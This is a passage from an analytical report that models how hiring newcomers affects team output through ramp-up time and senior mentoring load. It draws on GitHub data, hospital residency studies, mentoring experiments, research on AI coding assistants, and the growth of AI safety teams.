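When there are hardly any juniors, 47 percent of them succeed, compared with 40 percent at one junior per senior, a relative drop of 15 percent. Each additional newcomer also lowers the others' chances, so adding one raises the expected number of successes by less than that newcomer's own chance. By the straight line, the increase is 0.47 − 0.14x. The table applies this to a project with ten seniors. The last row is a range because Bloesch and Weber found a flatter line, 0.45 − 0.04x, when they included projects with more than two juniors per senior.

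| Newcomers with ten seniors | Each newcomer's chance | Expected number who succeed | Expected gain from one more newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 40% | 4.0 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 33–37% | 6.6–7.4 | 0.19–0.29 |

The congestion is fairly mild. Doubling the intake from five newcomers to ten raises the number who succeed by 84 percent, and that number keeps rising until there are more than three newcomers per senior.

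Congestion is also much weaker here than a fixed supply of attention would imply. If seniors had a set number of hours to share, and a newcomer's chance were proportional to the help received, doubling the ratio from 0.5 to 1 would halve the chance, but it falls only from about 44 to 40 percent. Many newcomers may not have needed help, because they came to fix one bug and never meant to stay. Seniors may also have spent more time on review when more people arrived, which would have left them less time to write their own code. Bloesch and Weber don't report whether each newcomer got fewer comments when the ratio was high, which would help distinguish these explanations.

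The estimates don't quite follow a straight line, because the chance jumps back up where the ratio is exactly one or two. Bloesch and Weber take this as a sign that one-on-one attention is especially helpful. But many of the exact ratios probably come from months with only one active senior, so the jumps may instead reflect a difference between how a pair works and how a group of 20 works.

Even mild congestion increases the number of newcomers a company must hire to grow quickly. In Bloesch and Weber's model of a research company, 8 percent of seniors leave each quarter and newcomers either succeed or drop out. By their formula, a company needs 0.17 newcomers per senior each quarter to stay the same size and 0.94 to grow by 30 percent a quarter. Without congestion, the same growth would take 0.81, so congestion raises the number of hires by about 16 percent. A company in the model therefore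 spreads its hiring over several quarters after good news instead of hiring everyone at once, as it would without congestion.

### What the GitHub estimate means for employers

The ratio isn't random, so the fall in newcomers' chances might have another cause. Bloesch and Weber worry most that more people join when a project is easy to join, which would make congestion look weaker than it is. This would be a serious problem in company data, because managers can choose when to hire. The main advantage of using GitHub is that open-source maintainers have little control over when volunteers turn up.

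The result also holds when the researchers change their method. The slope is between −0.064 and −0.075 when they raise the minimum number of contributions per project. The pattern is similar when they compare the same person across several projects, which reduces the sample to 646,843. It is also similar when they count only staying, or only reviewing, as success.

Other biases could make congestion look stronger than it is. A burst of publicity might bring in many people who contribute once and leave, which would raise the ratio and lower the success rate without any shortage of help. Seniors might also lose interest in a project, leaving newcomers with less reason to stay. Each project's steady trend wouldn't capture such sudden changes. The definitions could also bias the result, because a newcomer who reviews someone's code in the first month immediately counts as a senior. When a project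 lets people review early, the ratio will be lower and the success rate higher, whether or not seniors' attention matters. Some of the seven-point drop may therefore be unrelated to seniors' time.

Bloesch and Weber accept that volunteers probably put less effort into onboarding than paid staff, so companies should have a higher overall success rate, but they argue that the slope is still informative. However, most juniors on GitHub contribute once and don't return, whereas most employees are still there after six months because they need the salary. Newcomers at a company who get too little help are more likely to learn slowly or stay on easy work than to leave.

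The GitHub definition of success is closer to a measure of retention than of productivity. A newcomer counts as a success by staying for six months or by commenting once on another person's code. Most newcomers at Ericsson never moved beyond the software-testing tasks the company first gave them, according to a study by Torkar and colleagues (2011) that Bloesch and Weber describe, but any who stayed for six months would still count as successes. A team could have good retention and serious congestion at the same time.

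If employees' learning slows by the same proportion as the chance of success falls, going from almost no newcomers to one per incumbent would lengthen T by about a sixth, from 12 months to 14. This is a rough guess, and the effect could be much larger on a team whose newcomers depend heavily on expert review.

### Hospitals in July

US teaching hospitals take on a large group of new residents every summer. Residents are doctors who have finished medical school and train on the job, usually for three to five years. Around July 1, the most senior residents leave, new graduates arrive and everyone in between moves up a level. If each year's intake is the same size, between a fifth and a third of the residents are new. The change is often abrupt, and new residents may take on the full duties of the group above them on the first day (Huckman and Barro, 2005, *Cohort Turnover and Productivity*).

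Huckman and Barro used patient records from about 700 hospitals a year between 1993 and 2001. They compared monthly changes in teaching hospitals with those in non-teaching hospitals, which have no July intake but treat the same seasonal illnesses. After the changeover, patients stayed longer in teaching hospitals, and death rates rose in major teaching hospitals, allowing for how ill the patients were. Priceonomics, a data-journalism site, reports estimates of a 2 percent longer stay and a 4 percent higher risk of death.

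The effect on deaths was larger in hospitals with a medium number of residents per bed than in those with the most, which had no significant increase. Huckman and Barro found some early evidence that those with the most supervised their residents more closely. The attending physicians, who oversee the residents, don't change over in July, and they know when the new residents will arrive. Roberto (2014) reports in *Employee Turnover* that Huckman, Barro and Hummy Song later described this kind of turnover as "planned".

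If supervision is the explanation, a team can take on many newcomers at once without much loss of quality, provided that enough senior people set aside time to supervise them. But length of stay and mortality don't measure the attending physicians' time. Attending physicians may put off research or teaching to protect patients in July.

The 2 and 4 percent figures also combine the effects of new residents arriving and experienced residents leaving in the same weeks. A team that adds people without losing any keeps its existing knowledge, so it should suffer less. Law and consulting firms would make a cleaner comparison, since they too start many recruits at once but lose people throughout the year. Huckman and Barro mention these firms but did not study them. Because each class of residents starts together, the July figures can't show whether ten people who arrive at once cause more disruption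 than ten who arrive over a year.

Barry and Rosenthal (2003), whose work Huckman and Barro discuss, found no July effect in intensive care units at 28 Ohio hospitals, and suggested that residents there may get more supervision. Mark, in *The July Effect That Wasn't*, is sceptical of the effect and says that doctors believed in it for years mainly because it seemed obviously true. The hospital evidence therefore supports the value of supervision better than it supports any particular estimate of the loss.

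### When newcomers outnumber trained staff

Will Larson joined Uber when it had almost 1,000 employees and was doubling its headcount every six months. In *Productivity in the age of hypergrowth*, he works through the example of a company with two untrained engineers for every trained one. All his figures are assumptions, and he calls the ratio "pretty worst-case".

The ratio follows from fast growth and slow ramp-up. In a company that doubles every six months and loses nobody, half the staff joined in the last six months and three-quarters in the last 12. Larson assumes that ramp-up takes six to 12 months, which gives between one and three untrained engineers for each trained one. His ratio of two corresponds to a ramp-up of about nine and a half months, so it is not the worst case under his assumptions.

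Larson assumes that untrained engineers are a third as productive as trained ones and that training newcomers halves a trained engineer's output. Two newcomers and one trained engineer therefore produce 2 × 0.33 + 0.5, or 1.16 times what one trained engineer normally produces. He also says training takes about ten hours a week from each trained engineer, which is only a quarter of a 40-hour week. The two figures agree if each newcomer takes ten hours, which gives an m of 0.25 per newcomer. If ten hours were the total, the three would produce about 1.4 times one trained engineer's normal output.

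Interviewing new candidates then lowers the trained engineer's output to 0.4 and the team's to 1.06. Finally, Larson adds on-call duty (responding to system failures), which lowers the trained engineer's output to 0.275 and the team's to about 0.94. At that point the team of three produces less than one trained engineer with no other duties.

That last comparison is unfair, as Larson admits, because a smaller company would need people on call too. With the same on-call duty, the lone engineer would produce 0.875, slightly less than the team of three. Slow ramp-up and mentoring don't make output fall in this example when m is 0.25. As m rises from 0.15 to 0.35, the range estimated earlier, the three people's output drops from 1.37 to 0.97 before any interviewing or on-call duty. The two newcomers are therefore a slight net loss when m is 0.35.

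### How many newcomers the seniors can teach

A team can calculate how many newcomers its seniors have time for. In the net-contribution model, a newcomer's mentoring load averages m0/2 over T months, so each newcomer takes m0·T/2 person-months of mentoring.

If the team hires h people a month, the flow becomes steady after T months. From then on, hT people are ramping up at any time, and together they occupy this many full-time incumbents:

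h·m0·T/2

Suppose that S seniors can each give a share c of their time, which supplies cS full-time equivalents. Setting the two equal gives the highest hiring rate the seniors can support:

h = 2cS/(m0·T)

If six seniors (S) can each spare a quarter of their time (c), m0 is 0.5 and ramp-up (T) takes 12 months, the team can hire at most one person every two months, or six a year. Multiplying this limit by T and dividing by S gives the highest ratio of juniors to seniors, 2c/m0. This ratio doesn't depend on T, so a shorter ramp-up lets a team hire more people per year but doesn't raise the number who can be learning at once.

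| Share of seniors' time for teaching (c) | Highest ratio, m0 = 0.3 | Highest ratio, m0 = 0.5 | Highest ratio, m0 = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

In Larson's example, each trained engineer spends half their time teaching two newcomers, which is exactly the limit when m0 is 0.5.

A team can exceed the limit for some time before anyone notices, because the load builds up gradually. If T is 12 months, a team that hires at twice the sustainable rate takes about three and a half months to use up its seniors' teaching time. By then it may have made offers to several more people.

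A team reaches its limit with fewer newcomers when they start on the same day, because they all need the most help at once. If n people start together, the first-day load is n·m0, so n can be at most cS/m0. The example team with six seniors could take three people, but not another three until the first group finished ramping up a year later. With two intakes a year, it could take two people each time, or four a year. It could take six a year only if they arrived in a steady flow, which is the reason to stagger start dates. For a single yearly intake to reach six, group teaching would have to halve each newcomer's m0.

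Under the formula, every newcomer needs the full amount of teaching, so a team that hires above the limit has a growing backlog of people waiting for help. The GitHub results suggest a smaller penalty, at least among volunteers, many of whom seem to manage with little attention.

Total output can still rise when a team reaches the limit. In the example, the seniors give up the equivalent of 1.5 people's work, while six newcomers at an average of half productivity produce the equivalent of three. But if a senior's time is worth three times a ramped-up newcomer's, teaching takes up the equivalent of 4.5 ramped-up newcomers' work, and the team is worse off while it keeps hiring at that rate. The right value of c therefore depends on both how much time the seniors can spare and what they would otherwise be doing.

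## What shortens ramp-up or reduces the load on senior staff

A team that has reached its teaching limit can hire faster if newcomers ramp up sooner (a lower T) or need less help (a lower m). Many measures lower one but raise the other. A mentor who spends more time with a newcomer raises m in the hope of lowering T, while a manager who tells newcomers to look things up themselves lowers m but may raise T.

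The net-contribution model gives a rough test for such trades. If a mentor's time is worth v times a ramped-up newcomer's, a newcomer falls short of a fully productive colleague by T(1 + v·m0)/2 person-months over the whole ramp-up. With T = 12 months, m0 = 0.5 and v = 1, the shortfall is nine person-months. If extra mentoring raises m0 to 0.6, the shortfall is still nine when T falls to 11.25 months, so the extra mentoring is worthwhile if it shortens ramp-up by more than about three weeks. With v = 3, that threshold rises to between five and six weeks. This assumes that the newcomer stays on after ramping up.

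### Assigned mentors

The best evidence on mentoring comes from a US call centre that sells television and internet subscriptions. *Should Workplace Programs be Voluntary or Mandatory?* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment there in which a lottery decided which new sales agents got a mentor. After two weeks of training, each pair was supposed to meet for 30 minutes a week for four weeks. The new agent wrote answers to questions about the work, and the mentor discussed them and gave written feedback.

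In some of the groups that started together, every new agent entered the lottery for a mentor. The 114 who were assigned one brought in 17 percent more revenue a day over the next two months than the 167 who weren't, even though some of the 114 never met their mentor. The estimated gain in dollars, $55 a day, is less certain.

Four meetings take only two hours of a mentor's time, which adds just over 0.01 to m for that month. For someone working full-time, 17 percent of eight weeks is about 54 hours of an unmentored newcomer's output, so the company would have gained even if a mentor's hour were worth ten of a newcomer's. Sandvik and colleagues estimate the company's net gain at about $578,000 over six months, or roughly $5,100 per mentored agent, after subtracting the cost of running the program and the sales that mentors missed.

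It's less clear that mentoring shortened T. If it had only brought agents to the same level sooner, the gain would have faded as the others caught up. In months three to six, the estimated gain was still at least 80 percent of its earlier size, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Mentoring may therefore have made these agents permanently better at selling. It also raised first-month retention by about ten percentage points, from 78 percent among unmentored agents, but the difference was no longer statistically significant by the second month.

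In the remaining groups, agents could opt out before the lottery, and 59 of 322 did. Among those who volunteered, having a mentor made no measurable difference to sales. The agents who opted out sold much less than the volunteers who didn't get a mentor. Sandvik and colleagues conclude that the agents who opted out would have gained most from the program.

An effect that large is hard to believe. If mentoring does nothing for the 82 percent who would volunteer, an average gain of 17 percent requires the other 18 percent to gain more than 90 percent from two hours of meetings. Some of the difference between the two sets of groups is probably chance. The direction of the effect is plausible, though, and the journal version, *Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?*, also reports it. A team that waits for newcomers to ask for help may have a low mentoring load because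 the people who most need help aren't getting it.

Mentors in this call centre lost potential earnings during each meeting, because commission made up over a third of agents' pay. In return, the company gave them about $10 in internal currency per meeting and told them that good mentoring would count towards promotion. It also put the meetings into both participants' schedules.

I wouldn't expect a research team to benefit as much from this kind of mentoring. Sales agents work alone and take similar calls all day, so a mentor can teach them something useful in half an hour. Someone learning to run experiments needs a mentor who has read the code and the results, which takes more than two hours a month.

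### Mentoring in software teams

Studies of software teams also support mentoring, but none assigned developers to it at random. *Onboarding in Open Source Software Projects* (Fagerholm, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) compared 20 mentored developers with 20 who had joined the same four projects without a mentor. Over 12 weeks, the mentored group was almost three times as active.

| Total for 20 developers over 12 weeks | Mentored | Not mentored |
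|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | 64 | 19 |
| Pull requests | 111 | 37 |
| Discussion messages | 251 | 92 |
| All activity | 426 | 148 |

The mentored developers were university students in a program coordinated by Facebook, which had flown them to California for a three-day kickoff. They worked in teams, and their universities had made the program part of the computer science curriculum. The unmentored developers had joined on their own, and many may have wanted to fix one bug and leave. Students with a course to finish would probably have been more active even without a mentor. However, the timing put the students at a disadvantage, because Fagerholm and colleagues measured their activity from the start of the program but measured the unmentored developers' activity from only a week before it was first recorded.

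More than half of the mentored group's activity consisted of messages that someone on the project had to read, so the study can't show whether the students' contributions outweighed the time the projects spent on them. Each project supplied a senior developer to mentor two student teams, with the suggestion that the mentor be reachable every day, but the published results don't include the hours spent mentoring.

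Buchan, MacDonell and Yang (2019), in *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development*, interviewed 11 developers and testers in eight organizations about what had helped them settle in. Nine named mentoring, more than any other of the 24 techniques on the final list. They also wanted employers to count mentoring as part of the mentor's job. Otherwise, the mentor has to do the same amount of other work in less time, and the load doesn't appear in any plan.

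Buchan and colleagues add that a mentor may not be worthwhile for someone who already knows the organization, the technology and the product. That fits the model, because such a person's T is already short and extra mentoring can't reduce it by much.

Remote newcomers may need more deliberate contact. *Please Turn Your Cameras On* (Rodeghero, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 267 software engineers who had joined Microsoft around the start of the pandemic. Some asked for less help than they needed because they didn't like to interrupt people they had never met. One had to redo work after misunderstandings that quick chats and emails hadn't cleared up. The paper recommends short daily meetings between managers and new hires. Fifteen minutes a day adds about 0.03 to m for the manager's time, which is little compared with the days a newcomer can lose by staying stuck without saying so.

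### Recently ramped-up colleagues as mentors

A team can also lose less output to mentoring by changing who does it. With T = 12 months, m0 = 0.5 and v = 3, payback takes 15 months. If a recently ramped-up colleague, whose time has a v of 1, does half the mentoring, the average v falls to 2 and payback comes at month 12. The newcomer still gets the same number of hours of help, so m stays the same.

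Some indirect evidence supports this. The mentors in the call centre were established sales agents, not supervisors, and their help was evidently good enough. Two of Buchan and colleagues' interviewees had mentors with less than six months in the job. Someone who recently set up the same tools is likely to remember what went wrong, and may be easier to approach with a basic question.

But a recent hire can't answer everything. Rodeghero and colleagues recommend that each newcomer have a technical mentor who has worked with the team's code for a long time, as well as a buddy from another team for general questions and introductions. A buddy from another team lowers the team's own m, but the other team has to spend the time instead. For research, recent hires could sensibly explain the tools and the codebase while seniors review experimental designs and conclusions. No study here has compared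 junior and senior mentors directly. If junior mentors give wrong answers, seniors will lose the time they saved to correcting the results later.

### Documentation and first tasks

Documentation mainly lowers m. One engineer in the Microsoft survey had asked colleagues many questions that the documentation could have answered. Another spent almost two weeks setting up a development environment and often needed a teammate's help with common problems that nobody had written down. A good guide would have saved the teammate's time and also shortened that engineer's ramp-up.

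Poor documentation can lengthen T. Respondents complained of outdated pages and of information scattered over too many places, and one said that searching for it had slowed onboarding a lot. If a newcomer spends a day looking for something a colleague could explain in five minutes, m is slightly lower but the team has lost most of a day. Some of the people Buchan and colleagues interviewed searched online before asking anyone, partly to avoid interrupting. Newcomers can learn about a programming language this way, but not why their team dropped an experiment last year.

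Writing the documentation also takes existing staff's time before the team sees any benefit. Suppose a guide takes a senior 16 hours to write and saves colleagues four hours per newcomer. The team recovers the time after four hires, or later if the guide needs regular updates. A team that hires one person a year should therefore write down less than one that hires ten. It can also ask each newcomer to correct the guide while using it, which moves much of the work to the person whose time costs least. One of Buchan and colleagues' interviewees said that adding to the team's knowledge base had given them a sense of progress and helped them gain the team's trust.

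Managers give newcomers a simple first task so that they build the software, submit a change and go through a review before having to solve a hard problem. Rodeghero and colleagues suggest something as small as fixing a spelling error. At Microsoft, the first submission often took a few weeks. A simple task can reveal a missing permission or a broken tool early, but in Microsoft's earlier data, a quick first submission only weakly predicted a faster ramp-up afterwards.

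A first task that someone needed done anyway has a clearer benefit, because it raises the newcomer's starting output (p0 in the model), so break-even comes sooner. The more explaining the task needs, the smaller the benefit. If a senior spends three hours preparing a task they could have done in one, the team is two hours behind, and the task is worthwhile only if the newcomer learns enough from it to make up for the lost time.

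Six of the 11 interviewees named internal documentation as valuable, but only three named a simple first task. One experienced developer preferred a complex task because it was a chance to earn the team's respect. Neither study measured how many weeks or hours documentation and first tasks saved, so the case for both is based on the mechanism and on newcomers' opinions.

### Staggered start dates

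Staggering start dates lets the same senior staff take on more new hires. In the earlier example, they can take six a year instead of four in two groups. T and the total help each newcomer needs stay the same.

About a third of the call centre's new agents had no chance of getting a mentor. 603 agents joined in groups for which the company had mentors available, but another 288 joined when it had none, usually because the mentors were still busy with other recent hires. Each mentoring relationship lasted four weeks, so one mentor could have helped up to 13 newcomers a year if they had arrived at regular intervals.

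When newcomers share formal training, as they did in the call centre, staggering their start dates means someone has to repeat the course. A team can avoid some of this repetition by recording the talks or letting people join in pairs. Staggering adds less work where most of the teaching is individual review, as in research. No available study has compared ramp-up times under staggered and simultaneous starts, and the mild congestion in the GitHub data suggests that the benefit of staggering may be modest for newcomers who need little attention.

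### AI assistance and ramp-up time

An AI tool shortens ramp-up only if it helps new hires more than it helps existing staff, because existing staff's output defines full productivity. If it makes everyone 30 percent faster, the team produces more, but the new hire is still the same percentage behind.

Customer support is the clearest case of newcomers gaining more from AI assistance than experienced staff. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a company that gave its support agents an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with those still waiting. According to the literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), an earlier version of the study covered 5,179 agents and found that newer and less-skilled agents benefited most, while the most experienced gained little. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence*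 (2023) reports that agents resolved about 14 percent more issues per hour on average.

This is probably because the assistant passes on what the best agents do. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, describes the earlier results as consistent with this explanation. Newcomers would then get some of the benefit of a mentor without using a mentor's time, so T would fall and m wouldn't rise. At Alibaba, however, AI assistance improved interactions with customers but not the rate at which agents solved their problems, and it disrupted the work of top performers. Support agents also deal with the same problems repeatedly, which gives an assistant far more good answers to copy than it would have on a research team.

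*AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise* (2025), from the vendor DX, measured how long newly hired software developers at six multinational companies took to reach their tenth pull request. Those who used AI daily took 49 days, weekly users took 73.5, monthly users took 84, and those who didn't use it took 91.

DX sells tools for measuring developer productivity, and the new hires chose how much to use AI. A bigger problem is that the figures may not measure ramp-up. After onboarding, the daily users submitted 1.3 changes a week and the non-users 0.65. At those rates, ten pull requests would take 54 and 108 days. Both groups reached their tenth slightly sooner, so neither shows the slow start expected during ramp-up. The daily users reached it in about half the time because they submitted about twice as many changes a week, both at the start and later.

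DX also quotes a Microsoft researcher who says he has a better than even chance of predicting a developer's output patterns two years ahead from their first ten pull requests. If he is right, the tenth pull request probably reflects the person as much as the onboarding.

A study of all 802 developers at a mid-sized software company found no sign that AI narrows the gap between junior and senior engineers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tracked the developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by 27 percent in the lowest tier of engineers, 42 percent among senior engineers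 and 39 percent among staff engineers, the tier above. The differences between tiers were not statistically significant.

The lowest tier includes people who had been at the company for years, so this is not a direct test of onboarding. Still, the result makes a large fall in T unlikely at this company, at least as measured by the number of pull requests. The gain was 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12 percent, and not statistically significant, in older ones. Newcomers tend to need the most help with old code, so AI may be least useful for the slowest part of ramp-up.

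### AI and the reviewing load

A newcomer who writes code faster with AI also gives senior colleagues more to review. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) tests for this effect in open-source projects owned by Microsoft. The 2021 preview of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, officially supported only five programming languages. The study compares 1,186 contributors who used those languages with 513 who used others, over the year before and the year after the preview's release.

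The study defined core contributors as the quarter who had made the most commits before the release. After it, they reviewed 6.5 percent more pull requests and made 19 percent fewer commits of their own. Less active contributors made up to 43.5 percent more commits, and pull requests needed slightly more rework before projects accepted them.

Extra reviews alone are unlikely to explain the 19 percent drop, unless each one took much longer. Part of the drop may be statistical, because people who are very active one year tend to be less active the next, and inactive people tend to become more active, with or without Copilot. The study's main equation doesn't separately measure how core contributors changed in the unsupported languages, so the estimated effect of AI may include some of this change. The rise in reviewing is harder to explain that way. The data also end in mid-2022, when Copilot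 was much less capable than current tools, and don't show who used it.

Much more recent data from He and colleagues cover a company where AI tools wrote most of the code by the end of the study period. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
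| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company sent most of the extra work to automated reviewers. It saw no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, though that measure can miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

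Newcomers also learn from code reviews. Going by the figures in the table, the average developer had about eight pull requests a month with written human comments before the change and about nine afterwards, but the share of their pull requests that received such comments fell from two-fifths to a fifth. A newcomer could now submit a lot of code that no experienced person has discussed with them. This would keep m down at first, but T might well be longer, because mistaken habits would go uncorrected until they caused a problem.

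None of these studies counted the questions newcomers asked, so we don't know whether AI now answers the ones they used to ask senior staff. It probably answers many general questions, since newcomers were already looking those up online before AI assistants were common. But an assistant can answer questions about a particular team's decisions only if somebody has written down the reasons. Xu and colleagues cite earlier Copilot research with mixed findings on how much coordination people still have to do. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers with access to Copilot spent less of their effort on managing projects, while Song and colleagues found that projects needed more time to coordinate and integrate the additional code.

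The evidence on review is firmer. Reviewers can spend more hours on newcomers' AI-written code, which raises m, or approve more of it unread, which lowers m but removes some of the teaching. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. A team that is training people could save time by letting established developers' routine changes skip it, and keep written comments for newcomers' work. It could also ask newcomers to explain a change before a senior reads it, so that the senior doesn't spend an hour discovering that the newcomer doesn't understand it.

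## How fast a small AI safety team can grow before its output falls

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of ramp-up time or mentoring load in an AI safety team, a team that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. The available evidence is limited to hours set by training programs, interviews with people who hire, and organizations' accounts of their own growth. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, warns that the only available sources are often outdated or unreliable. A calculation for such a team therefore has to use values of T and m0 from other jobs, and evidence from the field can only help judge which values are plausible.

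### Mentor hours and time to independence

The clearest figures for mentors' hours come from MATS, a program that pairs people starting out in AI safety research with experienced researchers for a few months. For summer 2025, MATS (2025) promised each fellow at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus more frequent Slack messages. MATS has also written that mentors often have only one or two hours a week for technical discussion of fellows' research. In a 40-hour week, one hour is an m of 0.025 and two hours is 0.05, far below the 0.15 to 0.35 that employer surveys suggest.

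A figure of 0.05 is probably too low for a team to plan on. The hours cover meetings but not the time a mentor spends reading drafts or answering messages. MATS also pays other people to help. In its spring 2024 extension, which had 36 fellows, research managers met with fellows weekly and supported their papers. A fellow's project can also usually fail without delaying the mentor's own team, while an employee's mistakes may affect a colleague's experiment.

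MATS fellows also need less teaching than most beginners. In *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues wrote that the program prefers applicants who are "90 percent of the way there", because the necessary skills usually take years to develop and the research phase lasted ten weeks at the time. Based on 31 interviews, they reported that capable experimental researchers from outside AI safety can need six months or more of further training. People who want to develop new research directions often take even longer to produce useful work.

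In a second round of 23 interviews in late 2025, hiring managers told MATS that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish truly independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision, which gives a rough lower limit on the time to independence. About three-quarters of fellows stay on for another six to 12 months after a 12-week research phase, according to *Applying to MATS*, for a total of nine to 15 months of supported research. Like Ericsson's support period for new developers, this is a program length, not a measured ramp-up time, but it makes a T of 12 months look reasonable for someone new to the field.

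Estimates for non-research staff are much shorter. In a discussion of *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, a commenter quoted participants who thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles within weeks. The commenter doubted this, unless the person got a lot of individual mentoring. Neither side offered data.

The shortest figure comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. In its one-year update, it reported that new employees were typically ready to contribute to core projects within one or two weeks (Apollo Research, 2024). This figure is self-reported and measures the time to a first contribution, which at Microsoft was a poor predictor of how long the rest of a newcomer's ramp-up would take.

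### Is mentoring what limits hiring?

People who hire for AI safety mostly say in interviews that they lack senior staff to supervise newcomers. According to MATS, each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers, so organizations choose candidates who need little supervision. This is onboarding congestion, although MATS gives no figure for how many juniors is too many. A shortage of candidates is unlikely to be the problem, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026.

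80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) also calls research management a substantial bottleneck and says the field needs people who have managed and grown teams of 30 or more. In a comment on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, quoted the team's April 2024 view that growth was "likely to be bottlenecked on management capacity".

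These statements agree, but their sources overlap. The 80,000 Hours article began as a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who co-runs MATS and worked on both MATS reports, and the 2026 review relies on the second report for its account of mentoring. MATS describes that report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The one exception among its interviewees was that some larger organizations had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits.

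Several organizations have grown quickly anyway. All the figures below are self-reports, and the yearly rates are calculated from them.

| Organization | Headcount | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | 7 to 15 full-time equivalents | About eight months to May 2024 | About 210% |
| Apollo Research | 15 to about 35 | May 2024 to 2026 | About 50% |
| GovAI, research team | 11 to 17 | 2025 | 55% |
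| UK AISI, technical team | More than 30 researchers | By May 2024 | Not known |

The figure of 35 comes from Apollo Research's *People Ops, Associate/Senior Associate (Expression of Interest)*, a 2026 job advertisement that also includes a target of growing by at least another 50 percent. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo had three people in its San Francisco office and aimed to have ten or more there by the end of the year. GovAI (2026), which researches AI policy, grew partly by offering longer-term roles to three of its former scholars, who should ramp up faster than outsiders because they already know the organization. UK AISI, a government institute that tests AI models, had resources that a small non-profit doesn't.

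None of these organizations reports that its output fell while it grew, but none reports measuring it. If the eight people Apollo added in its first growth spurt had arrived at a steady rate and been slow to ramp up (T = 12 months and m0 = 0.5), output would have been 14 percent lower after four months than at the start, and would have recovered only at the end of the eight-month spurt.

In Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), the leaders wrote that five more recruits had contributed quickly to research papers and model tests. Neither update lists onboarding among the organization's problems. But both also ask for donations, so they would be unlikely to mention it if new staff had slowed everyone down.

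### A six-person team that doubles in a year

Suppose a team has six fully productive members and hires one person at the end of months 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Nobody leaves, so the team has 12 people by the end of the year. Each new hire's output and mentoring load change linearly over time, as in the net-contribution model.

Take T = 12 months and m0 = 0.5 to begin with. At month 4, the team has two newcomers, who joined three months and one month ago. They produce 3/12 and 1/12 of a full workload, or 0.33 together. Their mentoring loads are 0.5 × 9/12 and 0.5 × 11/12, or 0.83 together. The team therefore produces 6 + 0.33 − 0.83 = 5.5, which is 8 percent less than before it started hiring. The same sum for later months gives:

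| Month | Newcomers | Their output | Incumbents' time spent on them | Team output | Share of the original six's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 5.5 | 14% |
| 8 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 6.0 | 22% |
| 12 | 6 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 7.5 | 25% |

The team is back at its old output by month 8. At the end of the year, it has twice as many people and produces 25 percent more. Mentoring then takes a quarter of the original six members' time, and that share stays the same as long as the team keeps hiring at this rate and those six do all the mentoring.

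When people join at a steady rate, the largest drop in team output equals the largest accumulated loss from one hire multiplied by the number of hires per month. In this example, each hire puts the team at most one person-month behind, and the team hires one person every two months, so output falls by up to half a person's work. Output is lowest when the first hire begins to add more work than they take from others, and it returns to its old level when that hire has made up the accumulated loss.

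The table below applies this shortcut to three kinds of newcomer. In the fast case, T is six months and m0 is 0.25, which might suit someone who has already worked with the team as a fellow and joins a project with a defined question. The middle case is the one above. In the slow case, T is 24 months and m0 is 0.5, which might suit someone who has to learn to choose research questions and lead the work.

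| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest loss on one hire (person-months) | 0.15 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Largest dip in team output | 1% | 8% | 17% |
| When the dip is deepest | Month 1 | Month 4 | Month 8 |
| Output back at its old level | Month 2 | Month 8 | Month 16 |
| All lost work made up | Month 4 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
| Output after one year, compared with the start | 169% | 125% | 88% |
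| Original six's time on mentoring, if hiring continues | 6% | 25% | 50% |

Hiring one person every two months makes the team two-thirds more productive within a year in the fast case and an eighth less productive in the slow one. A team that doesn't know which kind of newcomer it is hiring can't tell whether that pace is too fast.

In the slow case, if the team stops growing at 12 people, output returns to its old level at month 14 instead of month 16, and mentoring takes at most about 38 percent of the original six members' time. Mentoring reaches half their time only if the team keeps hiring for a second year.

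The percentages are based on continuous hiring, but people arrive one at a time. In the fast case, a new hire lowers output by 4 percent on the first day and becomes a net gain after about five weeks. In the middle case, output is 12.5 percent below its old level just after the second and third arrivals, and partly recovers before the next person joins.

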